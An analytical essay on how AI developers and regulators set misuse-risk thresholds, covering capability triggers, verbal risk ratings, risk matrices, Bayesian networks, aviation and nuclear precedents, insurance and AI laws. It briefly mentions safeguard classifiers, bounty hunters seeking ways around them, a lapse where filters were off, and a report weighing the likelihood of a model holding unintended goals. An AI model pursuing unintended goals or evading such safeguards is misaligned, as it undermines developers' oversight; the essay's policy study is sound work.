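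## Capability thresholds and verbal ratings as substitutes

AI companies have to decide what to do with a new model even when nobody can agree on a range of probabilities for its misuse. Most of them study the model rather than potential attackers, testing what it can do and adding safeguards if it can do too much. They then describe the remaining risk in words such as "low". They can do all this without stating a probability of attack, but their choices may still depend on one.

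### From test to safeguard

A company names the dangerous abilities in advance, and if a model turns out to have one, the safeguards usually have to be in place before release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has two such thresholds for misuse, both about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and has two levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented new ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the cyber threshold in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

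| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to get and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
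| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

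A "novice" in OpenAI's biological threshold is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

Anthropic's policy calls for a set of safeguards named ASL-3 when a Claude model crosses the threshold for known weapons. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic also vets users who need an exemption, pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and guards the model against theft.

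Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company measured the ability. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had set the trigger at 2.8 times, or a score of about 70%.

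A trigger is only useful if the safeguards it triggers are running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and that it downgraded its own February verdict.

Companies can also act without a trigger. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause in cases its listed commitments don't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development.

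### When a company cannot rule it out

Claude Opus 4 scored below the trigger in the planning trial, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. The trial left some doubt because the margin of error on the 63% was 13 points. If the 25% was exact, the true ratio could have been anywhere from 2 to 3.

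Anthropic has since required the same safeguards for every model at least roughly as capable as Opus 4. It now runs the expensive trial only on weaker models, where a low score could show that they don't need all of those safeguards.

OpenAI has acted in a similar way. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that in late 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cyberattacks. Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did with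 tools. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework originally did not specify how to respond to Critical models. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to revise the framework.

Acting on doubt is sensible when the tests are unreliable, but nobody can completely rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, so somebody has to judge how much doubt is too much. Suppose a package of safeguards costs $100 million a year and is useful only if the model has the ability. If the safeguards would then prevent an expected $2 billion of harm a year, they are worth buying when the chance that the model has the ability is above 5%. If they would prevent only $200 million, the chance has to be above 50%. How much doubt a company should tolerate therefore depends on the expected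 harm, which depends in turn on how many people would use the ability to attack.

### Using risk limits to set capability limits

The best-known proposal for combining capability thresholds with risk thresholds is *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They think risk thresholds have the better foundation, because people care about harm and a model's ability is only an imperfect proxy for it. The harm also depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

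A company with only capability thresholds may also treat different dangers inconsistently. It could, without noticing, set its cyber threshold at a point where the expected harm is ten times greater than at its biological threshold. With risk thresholds, it can use the same unit for both dangers, such as expected deaths. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

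Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk far less reliable than tests of what a model can do. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand the models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A company that is allowed to release a model only if the estimated risk is low also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

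They therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how an ability could lead to harm to find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company then mainly relies on. Because the risk estimates are weak, they should inform the choice of threshold but not determine it. For example, a company might keep its existing threshold if it had good reason to distrust a new estimate.

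Koessler and colleagues also criticised companies for asking whether an ability could cause a catastrophe without asking how likely that was. They thought this could make thresholds too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model.

Righetti and SaferAI have since done much of the modelling that the proposal calls for, but the companies have moved in a different direction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the first version of Anthropic's policy matched levels of ability with safeguards meant to keep the risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. The current version instead recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that its users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot make a commitment to meet that standard that holds whatever its competitors do.

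This standard limits likelihood, but it uses an adverb where Koessler and colleagues would have used a number. Anthropic's February report also discusses the likelihood of each threat, which they had accused the industry of ignoring. Koessler and colleagues' reason for caution still applies. The top of Righetti's 90% range for the baseline risk is 70 times the bottom, and a company could choose very different capability thresholds depending on which value in that range it used.

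### Who would try, and how often

A capability threshold can depend on a guess about attackers. Suppose a company decides that no AI model may add more than 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. It plans to measure how much the AI model raises science graduates' success rate at making a virus in a laboratory. It takes rounded entries from Righetti's model: 20 million graduates, a 26% chance that one who succeeds in the laboratory also succeeds outside it, and a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic. If 0.03 graduates per million try each year, each percentage point of laboratory success adds about 0.031 points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. The company should then set its threshold at a 9.6-point increase in laboratory success, close to the 10 points Righetti uses as an example.

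| Graduates who try each year, per million | Increase in laboratory success that uses up the 0.3 points |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | 96 points |
| 0.03 | 9.6 points |
| 0.3 | 1 point |

The company has the same limit and runs the same trial in all three rows. In the first row, it would need safeguards only once nearly every graduate could make a virus, and in the last, after an improvement too small for most trials to detect. So a company that adopts a ten-point threshold based on risk has implicitly accepted something like the middle row.

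Some of the companies' documents contain the same reasoning. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "expected harm", so judging whether a model has crossed it requires some view of how often attackers would use the model and succeed. Anthropic explains in its February report that it prioritizes biological threats because the expected harm is substantial "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small". It cites Righetti's paper for the claim that AI could materially increase the likelihood of such attacks.

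Righetti's comparison with OpenAI's framework shows how easily likelihood is overlooked. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In Righetti's AI scenario, which resembles OpenAI's High level for biology, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to about 14,000 a year. At $9 million per death, the roughly 12,000 additional deaths amount to about $100 billion a year, which is close to the level of harm that concerns OpenAI.

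The two amounts measure different things, so their similarity doesn't confirm that OpenAI drew its line in the right place. OpenAI's definition describes how bad an event would be if it happened. Righetti's $100 billion is a yearly average that takes into account how unlikely an epidemic is. An event that would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year costs an average of only $1 billion a year. Righetti's average also depends on the share of people who try, even if the model's abilities stay the same. It would be $10 billion if that share were a tenth of Righetti's estimate, and $1 trillion if it were ten times as high.

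Defenders of capability thresholds have a good answer for abilities that arrive suddenly. Suppose one model raises graduates' success rate from 1% to 2%, and its successor raises it to 60%. Any threshold between increases of 1 and 59 percentage points would lead a company to add safeguards at the second release. With the limit of 0.3 points, people's estimates of the share who try could differ by a factor of nearly 60, and they would still agree about when to act. They could also agree if the safeguards were so cheap that even a small risk justified them.

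A rough view of attackers is enough in such cases, but not when abilities grow gradually and the safeguards have serious drawbacks, such as classifiers that also block many legitimate biologists. The company then has to choose the level of ability at which to act. A laboratory trial can measure a model's ability, but it can't determine what that level should be.

A company could also set its threshold without considering risk, and so without estimating attackers, by refusing to let its model give more help than a library does. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 is only part of such a rule, because the help must also be "meaningful", and the help that matters is help that leads to attacks.

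### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the cyber thresholds of companies that had signed the safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They found that many thresholds rely only on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and are weakly linked to evidence. The wording is also vague, with Google DeepMind referring to "sufficient uplift", Amazon to "material uplift" and Microsoft to "meaningful uplift". Jackson and colleagues think thresholds should be quantitative even when the quantities are uncertain, because otherwise a company cannot tell when it is approaching one.

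They propose using Bayesian networks, in which analysts draw a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depends on which, and give each quantity a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities it depends on. When evidence about one quantity arrives, a computer updates the others by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whatever made the evidence more likely.

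Jackson and colleagues apply this to phishing in a made-up example. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model doubles the share of office workers who click on a fraudulent link, from 5% to 10%, and a 70% chance that it changes nothing. They therefore expect a click rate of 6.5%. They send emails written by the model to 100 workers, and ten click. This result is about eight times as likely if the model doubles the rate as if it changes nothing, so the probability of doubling rises from 30% to 77%, and the expected click rate rises to 8.9%. If the company had set its threshold at 8%, it would now add safeguards.

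The network would also update everything that depends on the click rate, such as the expected number of break-ins. Analysts could add an arrow from the click rate to the number of gangs, so that better odds of success attract more attackers. SaferAI's cyber models have no such link.

Analysts building a Bayesian network need a probability for every combination in every table, and the email test doesn't show how many gangs there are. For phishing, they can get this number from police and company records. For an epidemic, the table for the number of attackers would contain the same guess as Righetti's model. Bayesian networks may well improve cyber thresholds, but they do so by reintroducing probabilities, and a limit on the number of break-ins a network predicts is a risk threshold.

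### What readers take "likely" to mean

Companies usually describe the risk that remains after their safeguards in words. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new ones as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It concluded that releasing its models passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Verbal ratings are enough for this test if the benefits far exceed the expected harm on any reasonable reading of "low". Otherwise, the result depends on which reading is used.

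Intelligence agencies have long had this problem. In 1951, US analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the warning at the CIA, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and was surprised to learn that a senior official had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

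Later experiments found the same problem among readers. In the 1970s, researchers showed 23 NATO officers, who were used to reading intelligence reports, a series of sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. The officers disagreed widely about what percentage most of the phrases meant. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) tested sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Readers' estimates were much closer to 50% than these definitions allow, even when they had the definitions in front of them. Printing the range next to the phrase brought their estimates closer to the definitions.

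Kent's solution, a shared dictionary, would therefore only partly solve the problem, and it would help even less with rare catastrophes. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. The middle half of the forecasts in the follow-up survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%, so nearly all of them would fall into that category. Yet the early-detection programme is worth buying at 1% and not at 0.005%, whether the government values a death prevented at $1 million or $9 million.

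Readers also interpret the same word differently depending on the subject. Psychologists have found that people take "likely" to mean a higher percentage when the event is common. A "low" risk of phishing might be one successful attack per hundred employees a year, while a "low" risk of an epidemic might be one in 10,000 for the whole world. A company that rates both risks "low" doesn't show this difference.

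### Words that no result can contradict

SaferAI objects that the word "significantly" makes a prediction too vague to test. The same objection applies to Anthropic's standard that users should not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.3%. Using the word in its normal sense, one reader could call this significant because the risk has doubled, and another could call it insignificant because the risk has risen by only 0.15 percentage points.

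OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" has the same problem when applied to actual data. The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial with novices was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely. A larger trial could make that estimate more precise but could not determine whether an increase of that size counts as meaningful.

Numerical probabilities have little advantage over verbal ratings for the rarest events, because observed outcomes barely test either. The objection that verbal ratings are vague is strongest for common attacks, such as phishing, and for single steps, such as success in the laboratory.

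Verbal ratings are also harder to combine than percentages. The contents list of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that one severe form of misalignment (a model having goals its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely". It lists four supporting claims, two of which call it "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Whether the conclusion follows depends on which probabilities the words stand for and how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 40%, each judged from a starting point of 50%. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, they bring the probability down to about 3%. If all four are the same evidence, it stays near 20%. A critic who has the percentages can calculate how much the conclusion depends on the evidence being independent.

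### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank risks described in words by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, often shown by a colour from green to red. Koessler and colleagues give a five-by-five matrix from an international standard as one way to express a risk threshold.

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that such a grid can rank risks wrongly even when every risk is in the correct cell. Cox began by requiring only that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one, where a risk's size is its probability multiplied by its loss.

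This requirement rules out any design in which a red cell shares an edge with a green one. Either the probability or the loss increases along that edge, so the risk increases too. A risk just inside the green cell at the high end is then larger than a risk just inside the red cell at the low end. The design therefore needs another colour between red and green.

If the lowest row of likelihood begins at zero, none of its cells can be red either, because each contains risks that are close to zero. The deliberate use of AI to start an epidemic that might kill millions belongs in the lowest row of almost any matrix, so the officials who design the matrix have to keep it out of the red category or accept that the ranking will sometimes be wrong.

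The ranking can even be backwards. For example, a matrix might divide likelihood into two levels at 50% a year and loss into two levels at $50 million. It rates a risk "low" if both are in the lower half, "medium" if one is in the upper half, and "high" if both are.

| Attack | Yearly chance | Loss | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by email | 65% | $10 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
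| Theft of customer records | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| Shutdown of a factory | 10% | $65 million | Medium | $6.5 million |

A company that dealt with the "medium" risks first would leave the largest until last. Cox found that such mistakes are most common when frequent events do little harm and rare ones do a lot, and that a risk matrix can then be worse than choosing at random. Deliberate misuse largely follows this pattern, from phishing emails at one end to epidemics at the other.

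Smaller cells in a risk matrix reduce the errors. If each cell spans a factor of ten in likelihood and a factor of ten in loss, the expected losses of two risks in the same cell can differ by at most a factor of 100. But officials then have to judge whether an epidemic has a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance, a judgment many of them adopted the matrix to avoid.

### What words do better

A phrase can indicate which way the evidence points, which a number alone does not. In an experiment by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, most people recommended a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did when they read that its success was "quite uncertain". Other people had rated the two phrases as expressing about the same probability, so the difference can be seen as a bias. It may also reflect information the patient might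 want, since a doctor who chooses "some possibility" may be telling the patient that there is a positive reason for hope.

Words can also express how good the evidence is. Anthropic's phrase "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" distinguishes a low estimate based on thorough testing from one based on very little, while "0.15%" would look the same in both cases. A range does this too, although the reader still needs the reasons. When a company gives its reasons, other people can check them whichever format it uses. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's verbal rating of "very low" for the risk from AI that automates research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

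The most common argument for verbal ratings is that a figure such as 0.15% suggests a precision that nobody has. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions than those who received verbal ones, and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals made the estimates themselves, using numbers worsened their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate.

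The defence of verbal ratings therefore holds better for the people who write risk reports than for those who read them. A safety team without forecasting experience may reasonably write "low, but with substantial uncertainty" in its first draft. But before a minister relies on that phrase to decide whether to spend $200 million, someone has to find out whether the team would also have called an annual probability of 1% "low".

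## Whether regulators need explicit numbers

A regulator can write a numerical limit into its rules instead of asking a safety team what it means by "low". Aviation and nuclear regulators have set such limits for decades. As Koessler and colleagues report, US aviation guidance says that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year. Between those limits, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

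### Why the limits work for aircraft and reactors

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can check the aviation limit by flying one aircraft until it fails. Manufacturers calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the parts. For example, three independent computers that each fail once in 1,000 hours will all fail in the same hour once in a billion hours.

Regulators derived the limit from accident records. They started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a rate of one per ten million hours. They then assumed that about 100 kinds of failure could destroy an aircraft, and divided that rate by 100. The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

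Inspectors can enforce a numerical limit on aircraft failures because they can check what goes into the calculation. They know which components the aircraft has, manufacturers can run each one until it breaks, and airlines report faults in service. A flight hour also means much the same thing on every aircraft, so everyone can measure exposure in the same unit.

Researchers can measure some parts of deliberate misuse in this way, such as a novice's success in a laboratory or the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks, but they have no comparable data on how many people will try. Misuse also has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour. Years would be a poor unit, because a model with 500 million users involves far more exposure in a year than one with 5,000. Counting conversations would not work either, because one person who finds a way round a filter can publish it for everyone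 else, whereas a computer that fails on one aircraft does not normally make the computers on other aircraft fail.

Even in aviation, the calculations are weakest where they depend on how people behave. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a fault in software that could push the aircraft's nose down. In 2018 and 2019 two crews, facing several alarms at once, could not regain control, and 346 people died.

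The one-in-a-billion limit also doesn't cover hijackers. European guidance on it explicitly excludes sabotage from the outside events that manufacturers must consider. After September 2001, the United States instead required airliners to have cockpit doors that resist gunfire and withstand a blow of 300 joules, about the energy of a 30-kilogram weight dropped from a metre. A manufacturer can test a door against that standard without knowing how often anyone will attack one.

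### A specified attacker

Nuclear security relies on the same idea, called a design basis threat. The regulator describes an attacker, and the operator has to show that it could defeat them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 rule describes trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, but it gives no frequency of attack. The attackers may split into groups and come through several entrances, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from an insider. The rule also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. US law requires it to stage mock assaults at each plant at least once every three years.

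Analysts do use probabilities for what happens once an attack begins. In a standard method from Sandia National Laboratories, they multiply the chance that guards intercept the attackers in time by the chance that the guards then win. If those chances are 90% and 80%, the defence works 72% of the time and the attackers succeed the other 28%. Because these figures assume that an attack is under way, analysts can calculate them without estimating how often attacks occur.

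Likelihood matters again when the regulator chooses which attackers plants must be able to defeat. US plants are not required to defeat an enemy state's army, and the commission left deliberate crashes by airliners out of the 2007 threat, relying on other agencies to prevent them. A regulator can defend such choices partly by arguing that governments rather than plant guards should deal with those attackers. But it also has to decide whether to plan for five attackers or 50, and it can hardly do that without judging which is credible. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the commission for dropping some weapons from the proposed threat after the industry objected. The office thought this made it look as if the commission had considered what plants could afford to defend against instead of what weapons terrorists might bring.

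An AI regulator could define a hypothetical attacker, such as a science graduate working alone with $50,000 and six weeks, and hire people to try to get round a model's safeguards under those limits. This would give companies a test they could fail, which a requirement to keep misuse "unlikely" does not. It is also the best argument that regulators can control deliberate attacks without estimating how often they happen.

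The reply is weaker for safeguards that face many attempts. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attackers like the graduate. If ten try over the next decade, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. If 1,000 try, at least one will almost certainly get through. A nuclear regulator can demand strong defences at a few sites and expect very few assaults, but an AI regulator deciding whether 99% is good enough needs at least a rough idea of how many people will try.

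### Percentages in the UK's risk register

The UK government puts percentages on deliberate attacks. It keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to a description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally qualifies for the classified assessment if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. An attack can also qualify without a number if there is credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable to it.

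Once an attack is on the list, officials give it a number. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three into one percentage. It is the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the attack, will happen at least once in the next two years. The register does not publish a formula for combining them. The percentage determines a score from 1 to 5:

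| Score | Chance over the assessment period | Intelligence analysts' phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
| 5 | Above 25% | From "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

The phrase "remote chance" covers the three lowest scores, so an official who heard only the phrase could not tell a 0.1% risk from a 4% one.

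Misuse estimates are precise enough to place in bands this wide, though forecasters would disagree about which band. Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is about 0.3% over two years, which would score 2. In Righetti's AI scenario, the figure is about 2.1%, which would score 3. Both figures are for an epidemic starting anywhere in the world, so they would need adjusting for a British register. In the follow-up survey, the middle half of the forecasts would range from 1 to 3 on the five-point scale.

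The register says that its scores for attacks are comparable with those for accidents and natural hazards, but officials assess attacks over two years and everything else over five. If a flood and an attack each have a 2% chance a year, the flood has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) justifies the shorter period by saying that malicious threats can change much more quickly. That is a good reason to reassess attacks more often, but officials could still convert both kinds of risk to a yearly chance before plotting them together.

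Secrecy causes another distortion. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) says that officials group some of the most sensitive risks and publish only the average of their scores. If a group contains five independent attacks, each with a 3% chance of happening and therefore a score of 3, the published score is 3. But the chance that at least one happens is 14%, which would score 4.

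These errors matter less in a register than in a licensing rule. The government uses the register to plan stockpiles, emergency services and backup supplies, many of which would be useful whatever caused the emergency. Officials also rate their confidence in each score and draw lines on the chart to show the uncertainty. No company loses permission to operate because an attack's score moves from 2 to 3. The register is therefore a precedent for using numerical bands to compare attacks with other dangers and plan for them, but not for using the bands as a legal limit.

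The guide says that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, and officials can include this effect when they score those attacks. But it classes the evolving impact of AI itself as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that officials assess separately. The UK government published the full *National Risk Register 2026* in July 2026.

### How insurers price terrorism

The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that insurers' prices are the best available evidence of how likely attacks are, even though insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. When terrorism cover was part of a wider commercial policy and the insurer charged for it, the charge averaged between 2.3% and 2.8% of the total premium from 2023 to 2025. In about 31% of policies, measured by premium, the insurer charged nothing extra. Businesses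 at unusual risk can buy a separate terrorism policy at a higher price.

An insurer that charges nothing for terrorism cover may still think an attack is possible. US law requires insurers to offer the cover and limits their losses, under a programme that expires in 2027 unless Congress renews it. If insured losses from terrorism exceed $200 million in a year, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, and insurers and the government together pay no more than $100 billion. An insurer can therefore set a price without estimating the chance or cost of the worst attacks, because others would bear most of that cost.

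The insurance industry doubts it could manage without this help. Woo (2005) argued in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* that even an insurer reasonably confident in its estimates might find the small risk of an extreme loss unacceptable without a government safety net. State insurance regulators take a similar view. Their association, the NAIC, describes the frequency, severity, location and form of terrorism as "inherently difficult to predict".

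Insurers nevertheless use models that contain attack probabilities. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, RAND, 2005) describes one from Risk Management Solutions, the company where Woo worked. The company asked experts about the coming year and turned their answers into three outlooks. In the standard outlook for 2004, the chance of at least one large al-Qaeda attack in the United States was 33%, and the chance that the group would use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was 10%. In a more pessimistic outlook, the figures were 40% and 20%.

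If the 33% had stayed the same for the next ten years, the United States would have had only about a 2% chance of avoiding such an attack, yet it did avoid one. Experts revised the model's probabilities twice a year, so this isn't a fair test of the 2004 figure, but it does show why an insurer would be unwise to lock one of those probabilities into a ten-year contract.

RAND used the model for a question that suits it better, how to divide federal security grants between cities. In the standard outlook, New York's expected deaths from terrorism were 304 a year and Chicago's were 54. The figures changed with the outlook, but New York's was always five to six times Chicago's. Yet its 2004 grant was only 1.4 times as large, $47 million compared with $34 million. Someone who did not trust the figure of 304 could still have argued from these estimates that New York's share was too small, although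 the best division also depends on where the money would reduce the risk most, which the model did not show. The model was much less useful for Jersey City, where expected deaths ranged from 0.004 to five a year depending on the outlook.

Insurance prices also measure the wrong thing for a regulator. Woo expected better security at insured offices to push terrorists towards less protected public places, such as railways. The insurers' losses would fall even if deaths did not. Similarly, an insurer that covered an AI company against lawsuits would base its price on the expected cost of those lawsuits. It would have no reason to count harm that nobody could trace to the company's model, or to care whether a filter merely sent attackers to a competitor.

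### Underwriters and imagined catastrophes

Part of the US insurance programme uses no attack probabilities. Each year the Treasury sends insurers a written scenario and asks what it would cost them. One scenario, quoted by Carpenter and colleagues, describes a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, and specifies the wind speed and direction. The 2026 scenario was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Insurers' estimates totalled about $14.6 billion. The government would have paid about $4.8 billion of that and later recovered the money through surcharges on commercial policies.

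For AI catastrophes, Carpenter and colleagues propose extending this exercise by having underwriters estimate each scenario's likelihood as well as its cost. The underwriters would work separately from the people who write the scenarios, and officials would combine the results. Both teams would repeat the process as they learned more, gradually identifying and pricing events that nobody had previously imagined.

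The proposal has an advantage over asking experts for the chance of "an AI catastrophe", because an underwriter examining a specific attack can ask which defences would have to fail, and a reader can dispute the answer. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because people have to work out how an alarming event would happen.

But the Treasury's scenarios are a precedent for estimating losses, which is easier than estimating how likely an attack is. Insurers know what they have insured in Ashburn, so they can estimate their losses there without knowing the probability of the attack. Treasury officials did obtain probabilities for cyberattacks by running a commercial model 10,000 times. The model gave a 5% chance each year that a ransomware attack on a large email provider would cause a group of 23 small insurers losses above $51.6 million,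 and a 0.1% chance of losses above $1.7 billion. The model's builders can learn from the many smaller attacks that cyber insurers see every year, but they would have no similar record for an engineered epidemic.

Detail can also mislead the people who make the estimates. In an experiment from the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although its event was only one way the first could happen. Underwriters who read vivid scenarios about AI may make the same mistake. One safeguard would be to also ask them for the probability of the whole class of attack, and to check that the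 probabilities of the scenarios within it do not add up to more.

Underwriters would also have less reason to be careful than in their usual work. An insurer that sells cover too cheaply loses money, but Carpenter and colleagues do not intend the exercise mainly as a way of selling insurance. An underwriter who only gives the government an estimate loses nothing by misjudging the risk of an epidemic that never comes.

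### What AI rules require

None of the main rules for advanced AI sets a numerical limit on the probability of deliberate misuse.

| Rule | What it says about likelihood | Is a numerical probability required? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" | No, but allowed | Voluntary |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Companies estimate the "probability and severity of harm" | No, but allowed | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding EU law |
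| California's SB 53 (2025) | Companies assess any "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe | No, the law doesn't mention one | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | As first passed, no release that creates an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No, the law doesn't mention one | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Koessler and colleagues report that 16 companies agreed at the Seoul summit to set thresholds, which they could define by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. A company can therefore keep its promise by setting only a capability threshold.

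The EU's code comes closest to requiring a probability. The AI Act, the law behind it, requires measures against the most serious risks from general-purpose models, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, to take account of the risks' severity and probability. Under the code, companies are to estimate both severity and probability, but they can use numbers, words or a mixture. A company can therefore comply with a matrix that rates an attack "unlikely" and its impact "high". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies define risk levels that must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. Adding risk estimates to those definitions is optional. The duties in the AI Act began to apply in August 2025, and the Act scheduled the European Commission's enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

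California's law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no numerical threshold for likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". So each company makes the first judgment about whether a one in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths, for example, is material.

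New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill that would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or doing at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to drop the ban and bring the bill much closer to California's law. If the ban had survived, courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. American judges sometimes do this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size, the same arithmetic used in break-even analysis. Under that method, judges rather than regulators would have had to assess the probability of harm.

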